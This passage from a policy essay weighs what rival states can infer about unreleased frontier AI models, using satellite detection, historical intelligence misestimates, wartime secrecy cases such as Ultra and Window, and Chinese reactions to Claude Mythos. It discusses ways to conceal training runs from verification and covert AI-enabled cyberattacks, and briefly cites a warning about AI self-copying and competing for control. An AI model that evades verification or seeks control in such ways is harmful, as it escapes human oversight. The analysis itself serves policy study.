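| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 6 × 10²³ |

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, without anyone's consent. Aircraft need access to a country's airspace, and getting electricity records requires the power company's help. Below 10 megawatts, none of these methods can distinguish data centres from ordinary commercial buildings. That threshold comes from a single open study, whose classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed the only four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller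 sites.

A state that tried to hide a site could probably conceal more. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult. They use the million or so chips without a known owner as a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster, but this limit is loose because it's more than twice the number of accelerators at Colossus 2.

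*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state could also hide a training run by splitting it among several small, innocent-looking data centres, or by blurring the distinction between training a model and running one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that underwater data centres would be hard to find by satellite, and suggests using the records of companies that supply specialised components to look for hidden sites.

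Outsiders trying to learn about an unreleased model can find the data centers more easily than they can tell what the chips inside are doing. The methods that could show this include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and devices attached to the chips, and all of them need the host's consent.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests fitting AI chips with hardware that can prove what training a developer has done. States could then match every publicly available model to a verified training run, and if they all matched, a large unverified run would be unlikely. But this wouldn't cover models that developers never release. The check assumes that nobody would spend billions on a model and not sell it, which is a weaker assumption than it used to be.

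### The papers that stopped

Outsiders can sometimes infer secret work from a lack of publications. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who two years earlier had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, was trying to persuade his government to resume nuclear research. He noticed that no new papers on nuclear physics were appearing in American journals and concluded that the United States must have a secret project. In April he wrote to Stalin, according to a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books.

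Flyorov was right, but he could not have inferred from the silence how far the Americans had got. Their first reactor would not run until December, and they would not test a bomb for more than three years. A rival that had treated the silence as proof of a nearly finished weapon would have been badly wrong.

Missing papers can also have an innocent explanation. Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941 because most physicists were doing war work. An American who noticed the gap in Soviet papers could have reasoned as Flyorov did and wrongly concluded that the Soviets already had a bomb project.

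His letter may have achieved little, since it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Much better evidence had reached Moscow in October 1941, when a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report that a bomb was feasible. In the museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that the Soviet government did nothing with it at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that information this good might be a trap. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after intelligence arrived about German work, but made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

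Flyorov could notice the silence because physicists had been publishing freely until then. AI developers already withhold much of their work for commercial reasons, so a missing paper is weaker evidence. If a company that had regularly published results suddenly stopped, a careful analyst would still have to consider legal concerns, an upcoming stock market listing and failed research before concluding that it had something to hide.

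### Which way the errors run

Several common mistakes make an unreleased model look stronger than it is. An analyst may credit one developer with a whole site that three companies share, or treat power capacity as power in use. Companies also exaggerate in their announcements, as Musk did. Developers mostly publish their successes, so their results make a model look more reliable than it is. A frightened employee's account of one bad test may describe an unusual case.

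Other mistakes lead outsiders to underestimate the model. Photographs of data centres are months old by the time an analyst counts the cooling fans, small or disguised sites go uncounted, and developers may combine several data centres for one training run. Epoch AI estimated in December that its database covered only 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Victims of cyberattacks also miss intrusions. Above all, the developer may have found a better way to train models.

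Outsiders' overestimates of computing power are limited by the number of chips factories have made and the electricity a site can draw, and better satellites, more permits and an occasional court case will tend to correct them. Better training methods can lead outsiders to underestimate what a model can do, without any such limit. More photographs won't correct that error, because a developer that needed a tenth of the computing power for the same result could still be working in the same buildings.

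## What rivals assume when they cannot see the frontier

A foreign analyst can count the cooling units and read the published proofs and still be left with most of the uncertainty about an unreleased model. Critics of concealment predict that the analyst will assume the worst. Governments have often had to guess at weapons they couldn't see, and satellites, inspectors and defectors later showed how accurate some of those guesses were.

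| What one side couldn't see | What it assumed | What was true | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet long-range missiles, mid-1961 | 50 (US Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (US Air Force), as forecast in 1960 | 10–25 launchers by the estimate of September 1961, about half a dozen by historians' later count | Sped up its own missile programmes |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002 | 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents and a revived nuclear programme | No stockpile, and no nuclear programme since 1991 | Invaded |
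| Soviet biological weapons, 1975–1989 | A possible breach of the treaty banning them, of unknown size | A secret programme employing tens of thousands of people | Asked questions and made accusations |
| American biological weapons after 1969 | A secret programme that outlived its official end | The United States had ended it | Kept building its own |

### The missile gap

The United States knew in 1957 that the Soviet Union could build an intercontinental missile, because Moscow announced a successful test that August and launched its first two satellites soon after. American analysts didn't know how many missiles would follow. The 1960 forecasts above come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), in which the Air Force also expected 700 missiles by mid-1963. The September 1961 estimate, which the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*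 reproduces, made a "sharp downward revision". About two weeks earlier, the agencies' figures had still ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a memo the State Department has also published.

Even the lowest 1960 forecast of Soviet missiles was at least double the new estimate, and the Air Force's was 8 to 20 times as high. The CIA (1975) later attributed the dispute to an "information gap of major proportions", which spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed in late 1961.

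The analysts had some evidence for a lower number. In early 1960 a small group from the armed services, the CIA and the National Security Agency searched for launch sites, and in April it concluded that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational one. The forecasts stayed high that year anyway, partly because spy planes had photographed only some of the country and the missiles could have been in the rest. An earlier scare about Soviet bombers had a similar cause. A spy plane photographed the bombers at one base in 1956, and analysts assumed that other bases held as many, but the entire fleet was there.

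The missile gap is the best historical support for the claim that a hidden rival looks far ahead. It also shows that a government can badly overestimate its rival without attacking it. The United States built more missiles and kept building after it learned that it had overestimated the Soviet force, reaching 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

### Iraq

In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies acknowledged having "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile but put it at 100 to 500 tonnes. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led inspection team, found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the analysts had reversed the burden of proof, in effect demanding evidence that Iraq didn't have the weapons.

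After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered an Iraqi nuclear programme much larger than American intelligence had known about. Analysts were determined not to miss another, and Iraq's record of deceiving inspectors made every gap in the evidence look deliberate.

Iraq was not a leader in anything, so the case shows a government assuming hidden weapons, not a hidden lead. The United States could also invade without much fear of retaliation at home. It assumed the worst about the Soviet Union in 1960 too, but the Soviets had nuclear bombers, and the United States only built up its own arsenal. In the worked model, the two cases differ in the cost of attacking. China and the United States can each retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the missile gap is the closer precedent for AI.

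### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials publicly voiced their suspicions, but some prominent American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Even then, Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev privately because they didn't want to endanger his reforms.

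The Soviet Union's large secret weapons program caused little alarm for over a decade because American officials had judged such weapons to be of little use to a country with a nuclear arsenal, and probably assumed that Soviet officials agreed. A foreign government that considers AI an ordinary commercial technology could similarly overlook an automated research effort.

Soviet scientists made the opposite mistake. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy chief, wrote after defecting that he had believed the United States was still running a secret biological weapons programme. In December 1991 he toured American sites, found them abandoned or converted to other uses, and changed his mind. He may have had reasons to present his past work as defensive. But his account suggests that Soviet scientists feared a nonexistent American programme in the same years that the United States worried too little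 about theirs.

Visible evidence explains part of the contrast between the missile scare and the calm about Biopreparat. The United States had tracked Soviet satellites overhead and had to guess only how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Few people outside Biopreparat had seen anything comparable from it, except an outbreak with a disputed cause. A partly visible capability may alarm rivals more than a completely hidden one, and the AI frontier is now partly visible, as Soviet missile capability was. But four cases can't settle this, particularly since historians remember mistaken estimates better than accurate ones.

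### Why institutions plan for the worst

An intelligence analyst who underestimates a threat may face an inquiry into a disaster, while one who overestimates it may waste money, which nobody is likely to notice for years. Suppose an analyst thinks a rival could have any number of missiles from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and expects nine times as much blame for each missile too few as for each one too many. The analyst minimises the expected blame by reporting 100 × 9/(9 + 1), or 90 missiles, although the average guess is 50. If a commander then adds a 50% safety margin, the country prepares for 135 missiles, more than the analyst thought possible.

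Nobody in this example lies, and each person may consider the margin ordinary prudence. An outsider reading the final figure couldn't tell how much of it came from evidence. The same would be true of a ministry's estimate of a foreign developer's unreleased models.

Budget interests can push estimates in the same direction. The Air Force, which would have received many of the new American missiles, gave the highest forecasts of the Soviet missile total, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. Self-interest may not be the whole explanation, because the Air Force also thought in terms of a first strike, in which even small numbers of missiles matter.

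Past mistakes influence later estimates too. American forecasts in the mid-1960s underestimated Soviet missile deployments, and critics used this to demand a harder line. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, prepare a rival assessment. The panel found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested that this might mean the system was already in service. On that reasoning, a lack of evidence could not have been reassuring.

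Some governments have come close to making worst-case planning a rule. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice-President Dick Cheney argued in November 2001 that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government should respond as if it were certain. Under that rule, the rival in the worked model would attack at a suspicion of 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

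Complacency has institutional causes as well. A warning creates work and expense for whoever accepts it, and officials who have invested in a treaty or a summit don't want evidence that the other side is cheating. Countries that think they are ahead are also slow to recognize that anyone has caught up. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953.

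### What Chinese officials say about closed American models

China's fullest official statement on the subject is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. He names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (translated in Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen warns that some countries can now find software flaws in bulk and carry out complex attacks automatically, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He doesn't claim that anyone has used either model against China.

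Chen, China's minister of state security, lists six AI risks in an essay that HK01 quotes at length in *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. The first is that hostile forces will use AI to spread rumours and threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the second is hacking. The fourth is what he considers an American monopoly. He says other countries are shut out by trade blacklists, technology controls and closed-source ecosystems, in which companies keep control of their models.

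Chen objects to closed models mainly because China can't have the technology, not because it can't see what the models do. The developers of the two models he names had already announced them and described their abilities. His essay is therefore evidence that a restricted model frightens Chinese officials, but not evidence of how they would react to a stronger model that hasn't been announced.

The essay is also public rhetoric. Chen's ministry gains importance when foreign threats grow, and the essay appeared less than two weeks before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, so he had good reasons to sound worried whatever his analysts believed. The essay calls for closer monitoring and more research into where AI is heading, which a ministry unsure of the American frontier would want, but so would any security ministry.

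Beijing publicly dismissed Amodei's call for slower AI development and continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman blamed "fearmongering" for disrupting global governance of AI, and that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Neither treated his warnings as a sign of how powerful the unreleased American models might be.

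A rival may disbelieve a developer's warnings as well as its reassurances, a possibility that critics of concealment tend to overlook. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes political analysts in Beijing who look to company accounts and opinion polls to explain American behaviour, and who expect to find a coordinated plot against China. Such readers could take a laboratory's statement that its model is too dangerous to release as advertising, or as an excuse for tighter export controls, and so underestimate the model.

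Chinese researchers can be more alarmed than the officials, though about something slightly different. In a blog post that circulated widely in September, Liu Shengyu of the Chinese developer DeepSeek described a future in which a tiny minority controls the most advanced AI and everyone else gets a feeble version. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison ChinaTalk calls abhorrent. Liu clearly thinks a permanent American lead would be decisive. But he is describing a future he wants to prevent, and his remedy is for DeepSeek to keep building open models.

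### What Beijing is doing

Private accounts show more worry about American power than the official replies to Amodei do. Two people familiar with official discussions told Reuters that Chinese authorities are deeply concerned that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Bloomberg's sources in *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (The Business Times) say officials see such models as potential offensive weapons and ask why Anthropic denies China access for normal purposes.

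Those sources also said that Beijing was not preparing immediate action against Anthropic or any other American developer. Officials were drawing up options for trade retaliation, such as sanctions or blacklists, in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies. None of these options would stop an American company from training its next model. The sources were anonymous and spoke before a summit, so Beijing may have wanted Washington to hear that it was anxious but restrained.

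The clearest evidence of action is China's effort to catch up. Mint (2026) reports that Beijing reacted to Mythos with alarm and pushed domestic companies to match it, and that in August the Chinese developer Z.AI said it had done so. Z.AI's co-founder, Tang Jie, had told staff in July that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. Chinese cybersecurity companies and state universities are also building AI agents and training specialists for both defence and attack, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) on the trade site ChinaTechNews, whose dramatic language calls for some caution.

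TechNews' *全球 AI 競爭格局重新洗牌* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that by late June security researchers were saying Chinese systems performed as well as Mythos in some cybersecurity settings. The overall gap could still be large. But a government that hears this, and then hears Z.AI's claim in August, has grounds for thinking it can close an American lead within months.

Engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the Journal that they trail by months or more. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people inside American companies "may see more dangerous things" than their Chinese counterparts. She uses this difference in what they can see to explain why Chinese researchers are less worried, since they tend to consider the danger remote if they haven't seen the dangerous behaviour.

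Chinese regulators take sudden jumps in AI capability seriously. Since 2025 their AI safety framework has included a warning about an unexpected leap in intelligence, after which an AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Pruet and colleagues argued that expecting such jumps could make a rival more willing to attack. But the framework is guidance on managing the technology, and NDTV describes Chinese officials applying it to rules for AI agents. The framework doesn't cover what to do if the leap happens in an American data centre.

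Trying to catch up makes sense for a government that believes the American lead is small, and also for one that believes the lead is large but that an attack would do more harm than good. China's effort to catch up therefore doesn't by itself show what Beijing thinks American companies have developed internally. Evidence that Chinese security services had mapped the power supplies of American data centres would be more informative. Martin mentions leaked documents that appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but the targets were in neighbouring countries.

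### What Washington can't see in China

American officials have the same problem with Chinese models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* calls China's progress towards the frontier one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, thought it "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good" and arrogant to assume that Americans must have the best models. Others pointed to China's shortage of advanced chips.

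Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models, like Sacks's six to nine months, mostly compare models that outsiders can use, so they would not change if China had a much better model that it had never released. Chinese engineers, likewise, can only measure themselves against the American models they know about. China's chip shortage gives Washington some independent reassurance about how good a hidden Chinese model could be. American developers have far more computing power, so Beijing has no such limit to rely on when it estimates what they could be running.

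So far China has been fairly easy to assess because its companies publish the weights of many of their best models, but that could change. In June and July the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to The Straits Times. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law. The scope had not been decided, and it was unclear whether the limits would ever take effect.

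In May, Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system under which companies would either keep the most sensitive models from the public or offer them only inside China. Xi praised openness at a conference in July, so foreign observers can find support for expecting either restriction or openness. If a ban covered only future models, Washington could still study the old ones but could not see how far the new ones had advanced.

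ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three scenarios. In the one it calls the black box, a Chinese laboratory builds a model as capable as Mythos, but outsiders hear only rumours of it because it stays inside laboratories and ministries. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Irene Zhang explains that the government would use the model itself, possibly for attacks, and let the company release only a weakened version. She argues that because China has several strong laboratories, the state could keep one company's best model and rely on the others to compete abroad.

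Three of her colleagues each gave this about a 15 per cent chance. One of them, Aqib Zakaria, objected that regulators don't test for hacking ability, so the company would have to tell the government that its model was exceptional, and the government would have to believe it. Zhang replied that regulators are probably in close enough contact with the companies to know already. When the host put the scenarios to several AI models, DeepSeek's gave the black box up to a 30 per cent chance and Moonshot AI's Kimi up to 45 per cent, but these answers are hardly evidence of Chinese policy.

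Zhang also cites October 2025 guidance from China's internet regulator, which tells agencies not to enter state secrets into models that aren't cleared for them. She infers that cleared models exist. These could be ordinary models on closed networks, but an American analyst who had just read about the export talks might reasonably worry that they are more capable models.

### Whether anyone assumes a decisive hidden lead

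None of these sources shows the Chinese or American government assuming that the other country already has a decisive hidden lead. Chinese officials fear what a known model could do to their networks, and Chinese engineers think they are months behind. Stamos speaks only of a possibility. American policymakers worry about a surprise, but their public estimates put the United States ahead.

This is weaker evidence of calm than it may seem. A security ministry that believed its country was about to lose everything would probably not say so in a magazine, because that would reveal its weakness and perhaps its plans. If it was preparing to sabotage a foreign laboratory, Bloomberg's sources might not have known. But treating the lack of evidence as proof of such a plan would repeat Team B's mistake.

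Most of the Chinese evidence also predates the Axios report of much stronger unreleased models, which appeared on 24 November 2026. Chen's essay, the accounts of private anxiety and the engineers' estimates all date from between July and September that year. They show how Chinese officials and researchers reacted when the most alarming American model was one whose abilities Anthropic had described in public.

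## Using an advantage without revealing it, from Ultra to stealth aircraft

A rival that suspects a hidden lead also has to work out what the leader could do with it. If the leader can't use a capability without exposing it, the rival has less to fear from a long silence. Cases from the Second World War and the Cold War show how governments handled the problem of using an advantage without revealing it.

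### Ultra and the convenient reconnaissance flight

During the Second World War, codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England read much of Germany's encrypted military radio traffic. From June 1941 the British called this intelligence Ultra. Germany could have cut it off by changing its ciphers, so every operation based on Ultra risked losing it for later ones.

The British usually protected Ultra by giving the enemy another explanation for how they had found their targets. When decrypts revealed the route of a convoy supplying German forces in North Africa, commanders sent a plane over the convoy before attacking, so that the crew would see it and the Germans could blame the plane for the attack. Admiral Andrew Cunningham used the same method in March 1941, when decrypts warned him that the Italian fleet was about to sail and he had a flying boat spot the ships. He also went ashore in Alexandria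 with his golf clubs, so that the Japanese consul would report that the British fleet was staying in port. In the battle that followed off Cape Matapan, the British sank three heavy cruisers and two destroyers and lost one aircraft.

Frederick Winterbotham, a Royal Air Force officer, supervised the distribution of Ultra to commanders. Small liaison units at the main headquarters showed each decrypt to a short list of people and then destroyed it. Officers below those headquarters carried out orders without knowing the reasons.

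A cover story is more believable for one success than for a series of them. If patrol planes normally found one convoy in five by luck, the enemy would learn little from a single discovery, but five in a row would happen by luck only once in 3,125 tries. The British therefore let some targets go. In June 1941 the Admiralty knew from decrypts where German supply ships were waiting in the Atlantic and planned to spare two of them. British warships ran into both by accident, and Germany lost those too. The German navy investigated and decided its cipher was safe.

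Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, never had proof that the British had broken the submarines' cipher, but he remained uneasy about its security. In February 1942 his Atlantic submarines switched to a more complex cipher machine, and Bletchley Park could not read their traffic for about ten months. A rival can sometimes take away an advantage with a routine precaution before it is sure that the advantage exists.

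The best-known story about protecting Ultra is almost certainly false. In *The Ultra Secret* (1974), Winterbotham claimed that Winston Churchill knew hours beforehand that German bombers would attack Coventry on 14 November 1940, and let the raid, which killed more than 500 people, go ahead to protect the source. The decrypts had revealed a plan for a large raid, but the British had not worked out which code word meant Coventry, and the Air Ministry expected an attack on London or the south. Churchill left for the country that afternoon, turned back because he thought London was the target, and spent part of the evening on a roof waiting for the bombers.

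The signs pointing to Coventry came that afternoon from the German aircraft's radio guidance beams, which British listeners could detect without codebreaking. The British tried to jam the beams but had set the jammers to the wrong tone. They also sent up fighters and bombed German airfields. Historians who have examined the records therefore reject Winterbotham's account. To protect Ultra, the British did make smaller sacrifices. They delayed attacks, spared ships, and withheld information that might have helped commanders.

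### Window, the trick both sides were hiding

Window was a bundle of foil strips that bombers dropped to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. Each strip was about 27 centimetres long, half the wavelength of the radar that guided German guns and fighters. Britain had it ready by spring 1942 but held it back for more than a year, because a single strip found on the ground would show the Germans how to jam British radar the same way.

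Britain held back Window, foil strips that confused German radar, for fear that Germany would copy it. The Royal Air Force first used it over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, and lost 12 of 791 bombers. That was 1.5 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent on earlier raids against the city. By then German copying was less of a threat, because Britain had better radar for its own night fighters and Germany had fewer bombers to send.

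Germany had discovered the same trick and tested its own foil strips in 1942, but Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, restricted the work for fear that the British would hear of it. Each side was protecting a secret the other already knew. The restrictions also hurt Germany by discouraging its engineers from working on a remedy. After Hamburg, German crews adapted within months with new tactics and a new radar, and German bombers began dropping foil over England.

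Britain could use Ultra hundreds of times without revealing it, but Window depended on one simple idea, so its first use gave it away completely. The British were probably right to prepare their own defences before using Window, but they could not know how much of the delay was useful.

### The F-117 and the B-2

The F-117 was an American attack aircraft that radar could barely detect. It and the larger B-2 bomber are the main examples in *Selective Disclosure*, a 2020 study by Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence policy institute in Washington. Mahnken recounts that the Air Force declared the F-117 operational in October 1983 and based it at a new $200 million airfield in the Nevada desert. The Pentagon did not acknowledge the aircraft until 10 November 1988.

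During those five years the F-117 never fought. The Air Force nearly sent it against Libya in 1986, but Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, was reluctant to reveal it. It first fought in Panama in 1989, more than a year after the announcement. So the F-117 shows that a state can own an advantage secretly for years, but it is poor evidence that a state can use one secretly. Weinberger's worry proved justified in 1999, when Serbian missiles brought down an F-117 and Serbia reportedly passed pieces of it to Russia.

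American secrecy also hid only how the stealth fighter worked and how many there were, not that the United States was developing such aircraft. An aviation magazine had reported the research in 1975, and Harold Brown, then defence secretary, announced in August 1980 that the United States was developing stealth technology. In 1986 a toy company sold a model kit of the supposed fighter, though it looked almost nothing like the real one. According to Mahnken, the Soviet Union raised its air defence budget by 8 per cent a year after the F-117 entered service. If that increase began when he implies, the Soviets were worried enough to pay for a response while the aircraft was still officially a secret.

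The Air Force handled the B-2 differently. It named the main contractor in 1981 and published the programme's cost in 1986, because members of Congress suspected the Pentagon of using secrecy to avoid scrutiny. On 22 November 1988, twelve days after acknowledging the F-117, it showed the public a finished bomber, almost eight months before its first flight. Secrecy had added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to the programme's cost, but it had not stopped an engineer, whom the FBI caught in 1981, from selling the Soviets information on the bomber's radar.

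The Americans lost little by showing the B-2 because the Soviets couldn't do much about it. American intelligence estimated in 1985 that Soviet air defences would stay vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least ten years. Mahnken presents the two unveilings as a way of making Moscow spend money on defence, and they may have done so. But his own account also gives domestic political and budgetary reasons for their timing, so Soviet analysts would have been at least partly wrong to see the dates as strategic. Brown's announcement helped President Carter's administration answer criticism for cancelling another bomber, and the programme's budget would soon have been hard to hide. The Reagan administration had accused Carter of playing politics with the news, so it waited until just after the 1988 election to show the aircraft.

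Green and Long describe a more deliberate effort alongside the unveilings, in which the United States apparently fed Soviet intelligence misleading technical details about stealth after learning from a French source what the Soviets were trying to steal. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could defeat stealth. The Soviets believed the capability was real but misunderstood how it worked, which is the best result a government can hope for when it reveals part of a secret.

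### When states choose to reveal

*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) theorizes that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it and an adversary would struggle to counter it.

A capability that is unique and easy to counter should stay hidden. One example is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military communications, which the Soviets could have defeated by fixing the weaknesses it exploited. By contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted radio messages to show that Moscow was lying. This was less risky because the United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications.

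The main evidence comes from American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines, which Long describes on a podcast, International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s this tracking gave Washington its best warning of a Soviet attack, and the Americans kept it secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness. After John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, revealed the secret, the Soviets responded with longer-range missiles, which let their submarines stay close to home under protection. By the 1980s the Americans could track the submarines again and believed that Soviet shipyards would find it very hard to build quieter ones. American admirals then spoke openly about the capability in Congress. One former official said they wanted to show the Soviets "the mountain", meaning an industrial lead too large to close.

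Long thinks peacetime is the best time to reveal such a capability. In a war, a state will simply use it. In a crisis, revealing it may make the adversary back down, but the adversary can then repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. This is a useful warning for any government that plans to keep an AI capability secret and reveal it in a confrontation.

The theory is about rivals who repair a weakness, but a rival can also copy what it sees. David Allison and Stephen Herzog discussed this danger in a published exchange with Green and Long, *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020). Britain had other ways to protect its bombers and Germany needed months to adapt, so the theory's two factors give no strong reason to have held Window back, but fear of imitation does. Long said in the 2021 interview that he and Green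 never meant their two factors as a complete list. Imitation seems the most important one to add for AI, where rivals copy each other's methods all the time.

In *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020), James Holmes, a professor at the US Naval War College, suggests reducing that danger by revealing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical data about how it does it. He also points out that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because its users never practise with it. Mahnken gives the example of the French army, which developed an early machine gun in such secrecy in the 1860s that it had little idea how to use it against Prussia in 1870.

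Mahnken's shorter essay, also called *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2021), gives a longer list of things to consider before revealing a capability: how much the rival cares about it, how the rival's bureaucracy would react, how quickly and at what cost the rival could respond, and how soon the state revealing it could produce something better. A rival that learns its codes are broken can change them quickly, which explains why governments guard codebreaking so closely. Mahnken also recommends that the United States hint at capabilities that don't exist, to make rivals waste money.

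In 1984 American officials announced that an interceptor had hit a missile warhead in flight. They had made the target easier for the interceptor's sensors to find, as part of a programme to mislead the Soviets about American missile defences. Deception like this can make a rival spend money, but a rival that fears a decisive lead in AI might spend it on sabotage. A government that has staged a breakthrough will also find it harder to convince others that it has nothing to hide.

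### What leaves a mark

An advantage is easier to hide when rivals can't trace its effects back to it. Ultra helped the Allies sink ships, but those losses had other possible explanations. Window, the foil strips dropped to jam German radar, was easier to identify because the strips landed in the fields around Hamburg, where the Germans could examine them.

If each use of a secret advantage has a probability q of revealing it, the secret survives n uses with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. At 2 per cent per use, the chance of keeping the secret falls to about half after 34 uses. If a cover story cuts the risk to half a per cent, it takes about 138 uses to fall that far. Each use is worthwhile only if it gains more than q times the secret's remaining value. A state that values a secret at 100 and runs a 2 per cent risk of exposing it should therefore want a gain of more than 2. As the secret loses value,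 smaller gains justify using it, and once it has almost no value left, the owner may as well reveal it.

The table applies this to an unreleased AI model.

| Use of the model | What outsiders can see | Other explanations available | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on the next models | Very little until better products appear | Ordinary progress, more computing power | The F-117 in Nevada |
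| Attacks through unknown software flaws | The intrusion, if the victim notices it | Skilled people, older tools, another state | Ultra |
| Repairing those flaws | A public patch for most of them | Human researchers, until patches pile up | Window, once Britain had its defences ready |
| Publishing scientific results | The result itself | None wanted | The B-2's unveiling |

### Research inside the developer

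Automated AI research comes closest to an advantage that a developer can use every day without exposing it. Ultra was useful only when someone acted on it, such as by attacking a ship, and that risked revealing the source. A developer can use one model to improve the next without touching a rival's networks, and its staff get the constant practice that Holmes worries about. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on this work voluntarily. If a developer stopped publishing them, outsiders would be left with estimates of its computing power.

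The secret could still get out. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, and the British public learned of Ultra only in 1974, almost thirty years after the war. Those people wanted to win the war and feared prosecution under the Official Secrets Act. By contrast, more than two dozen people talked to Axios about unreleased models while the debate at Anthropic and OpenAI was still going on. Foreign intelligence services could also learn about the research from one person with access, as the Soviets did with submarine tracking.

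A country leading in AI research would also have to turn its lead into better weapons, stronger cyberattacks or much faster economic growth before it could coerce anybody, and a rival could see at least some of these. So a leader could plausibly build up an advantage almost in secret, but exploiting it would be far more visible. This should reassure a rival only if the visible stage lasts long enough for it to respond, and a very large research lead might make that stage short.

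### Software flaws

A flaw that only one side knows about is among the most fragile kinds of secret. Long gives software as an example of a weakness that an adversary can fix quickly, sometimes with a few lines of code. By contrast, the Soviets needed years and a great deal of money to redesign their missile submarines after Walker's betrayal. Long thinks a way into a network not connected to the internet may be both harder for the attacker to replace and easier for the victim to fix, so by his theory it should be kept secret.

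Every attack gives the victim a chance to find and fix the flaw, and the fix protects everyone who uses the same software. An attacker can lower the risk much as the British did. It can make the intrusion look like the work of ordinary criminals, save the flaw for targets that matter, or wait until an independent researcher publishes a flaw and use the model to exploit it before victims install the fix. Nothing about that last kind of attack would point to an unreleased model. But a long run of unusually quick or skilful attacks would be suspicious, just as it would be if planes kept happening to find convoys.

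Anthropic took the other course with Project Glasswing, in which selected partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. Each repair uses up a little of the advantage, because nobody, including American intelligence agencies, can use a flaw that a partner has fixed. Attackers can also learn from each patch where to look in systems whose owners haven't installed it yet, and a cluster of patches can alert a foreign analyst to the advantage.

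In this case Anthropic had already announced the model, so the patches revealed little that the announcement hadn't. Patches would reveal more if a government ran a similar programme with a model it wanted to keep secret. The government might spread the repairs over several months, credit them to human researchers, or leave some flaws open. Leaving flaws open would be the kind of sacrifice that people wrongly believe was made at Coventry, since the flaws might be in the systems of hospitals or power companies.

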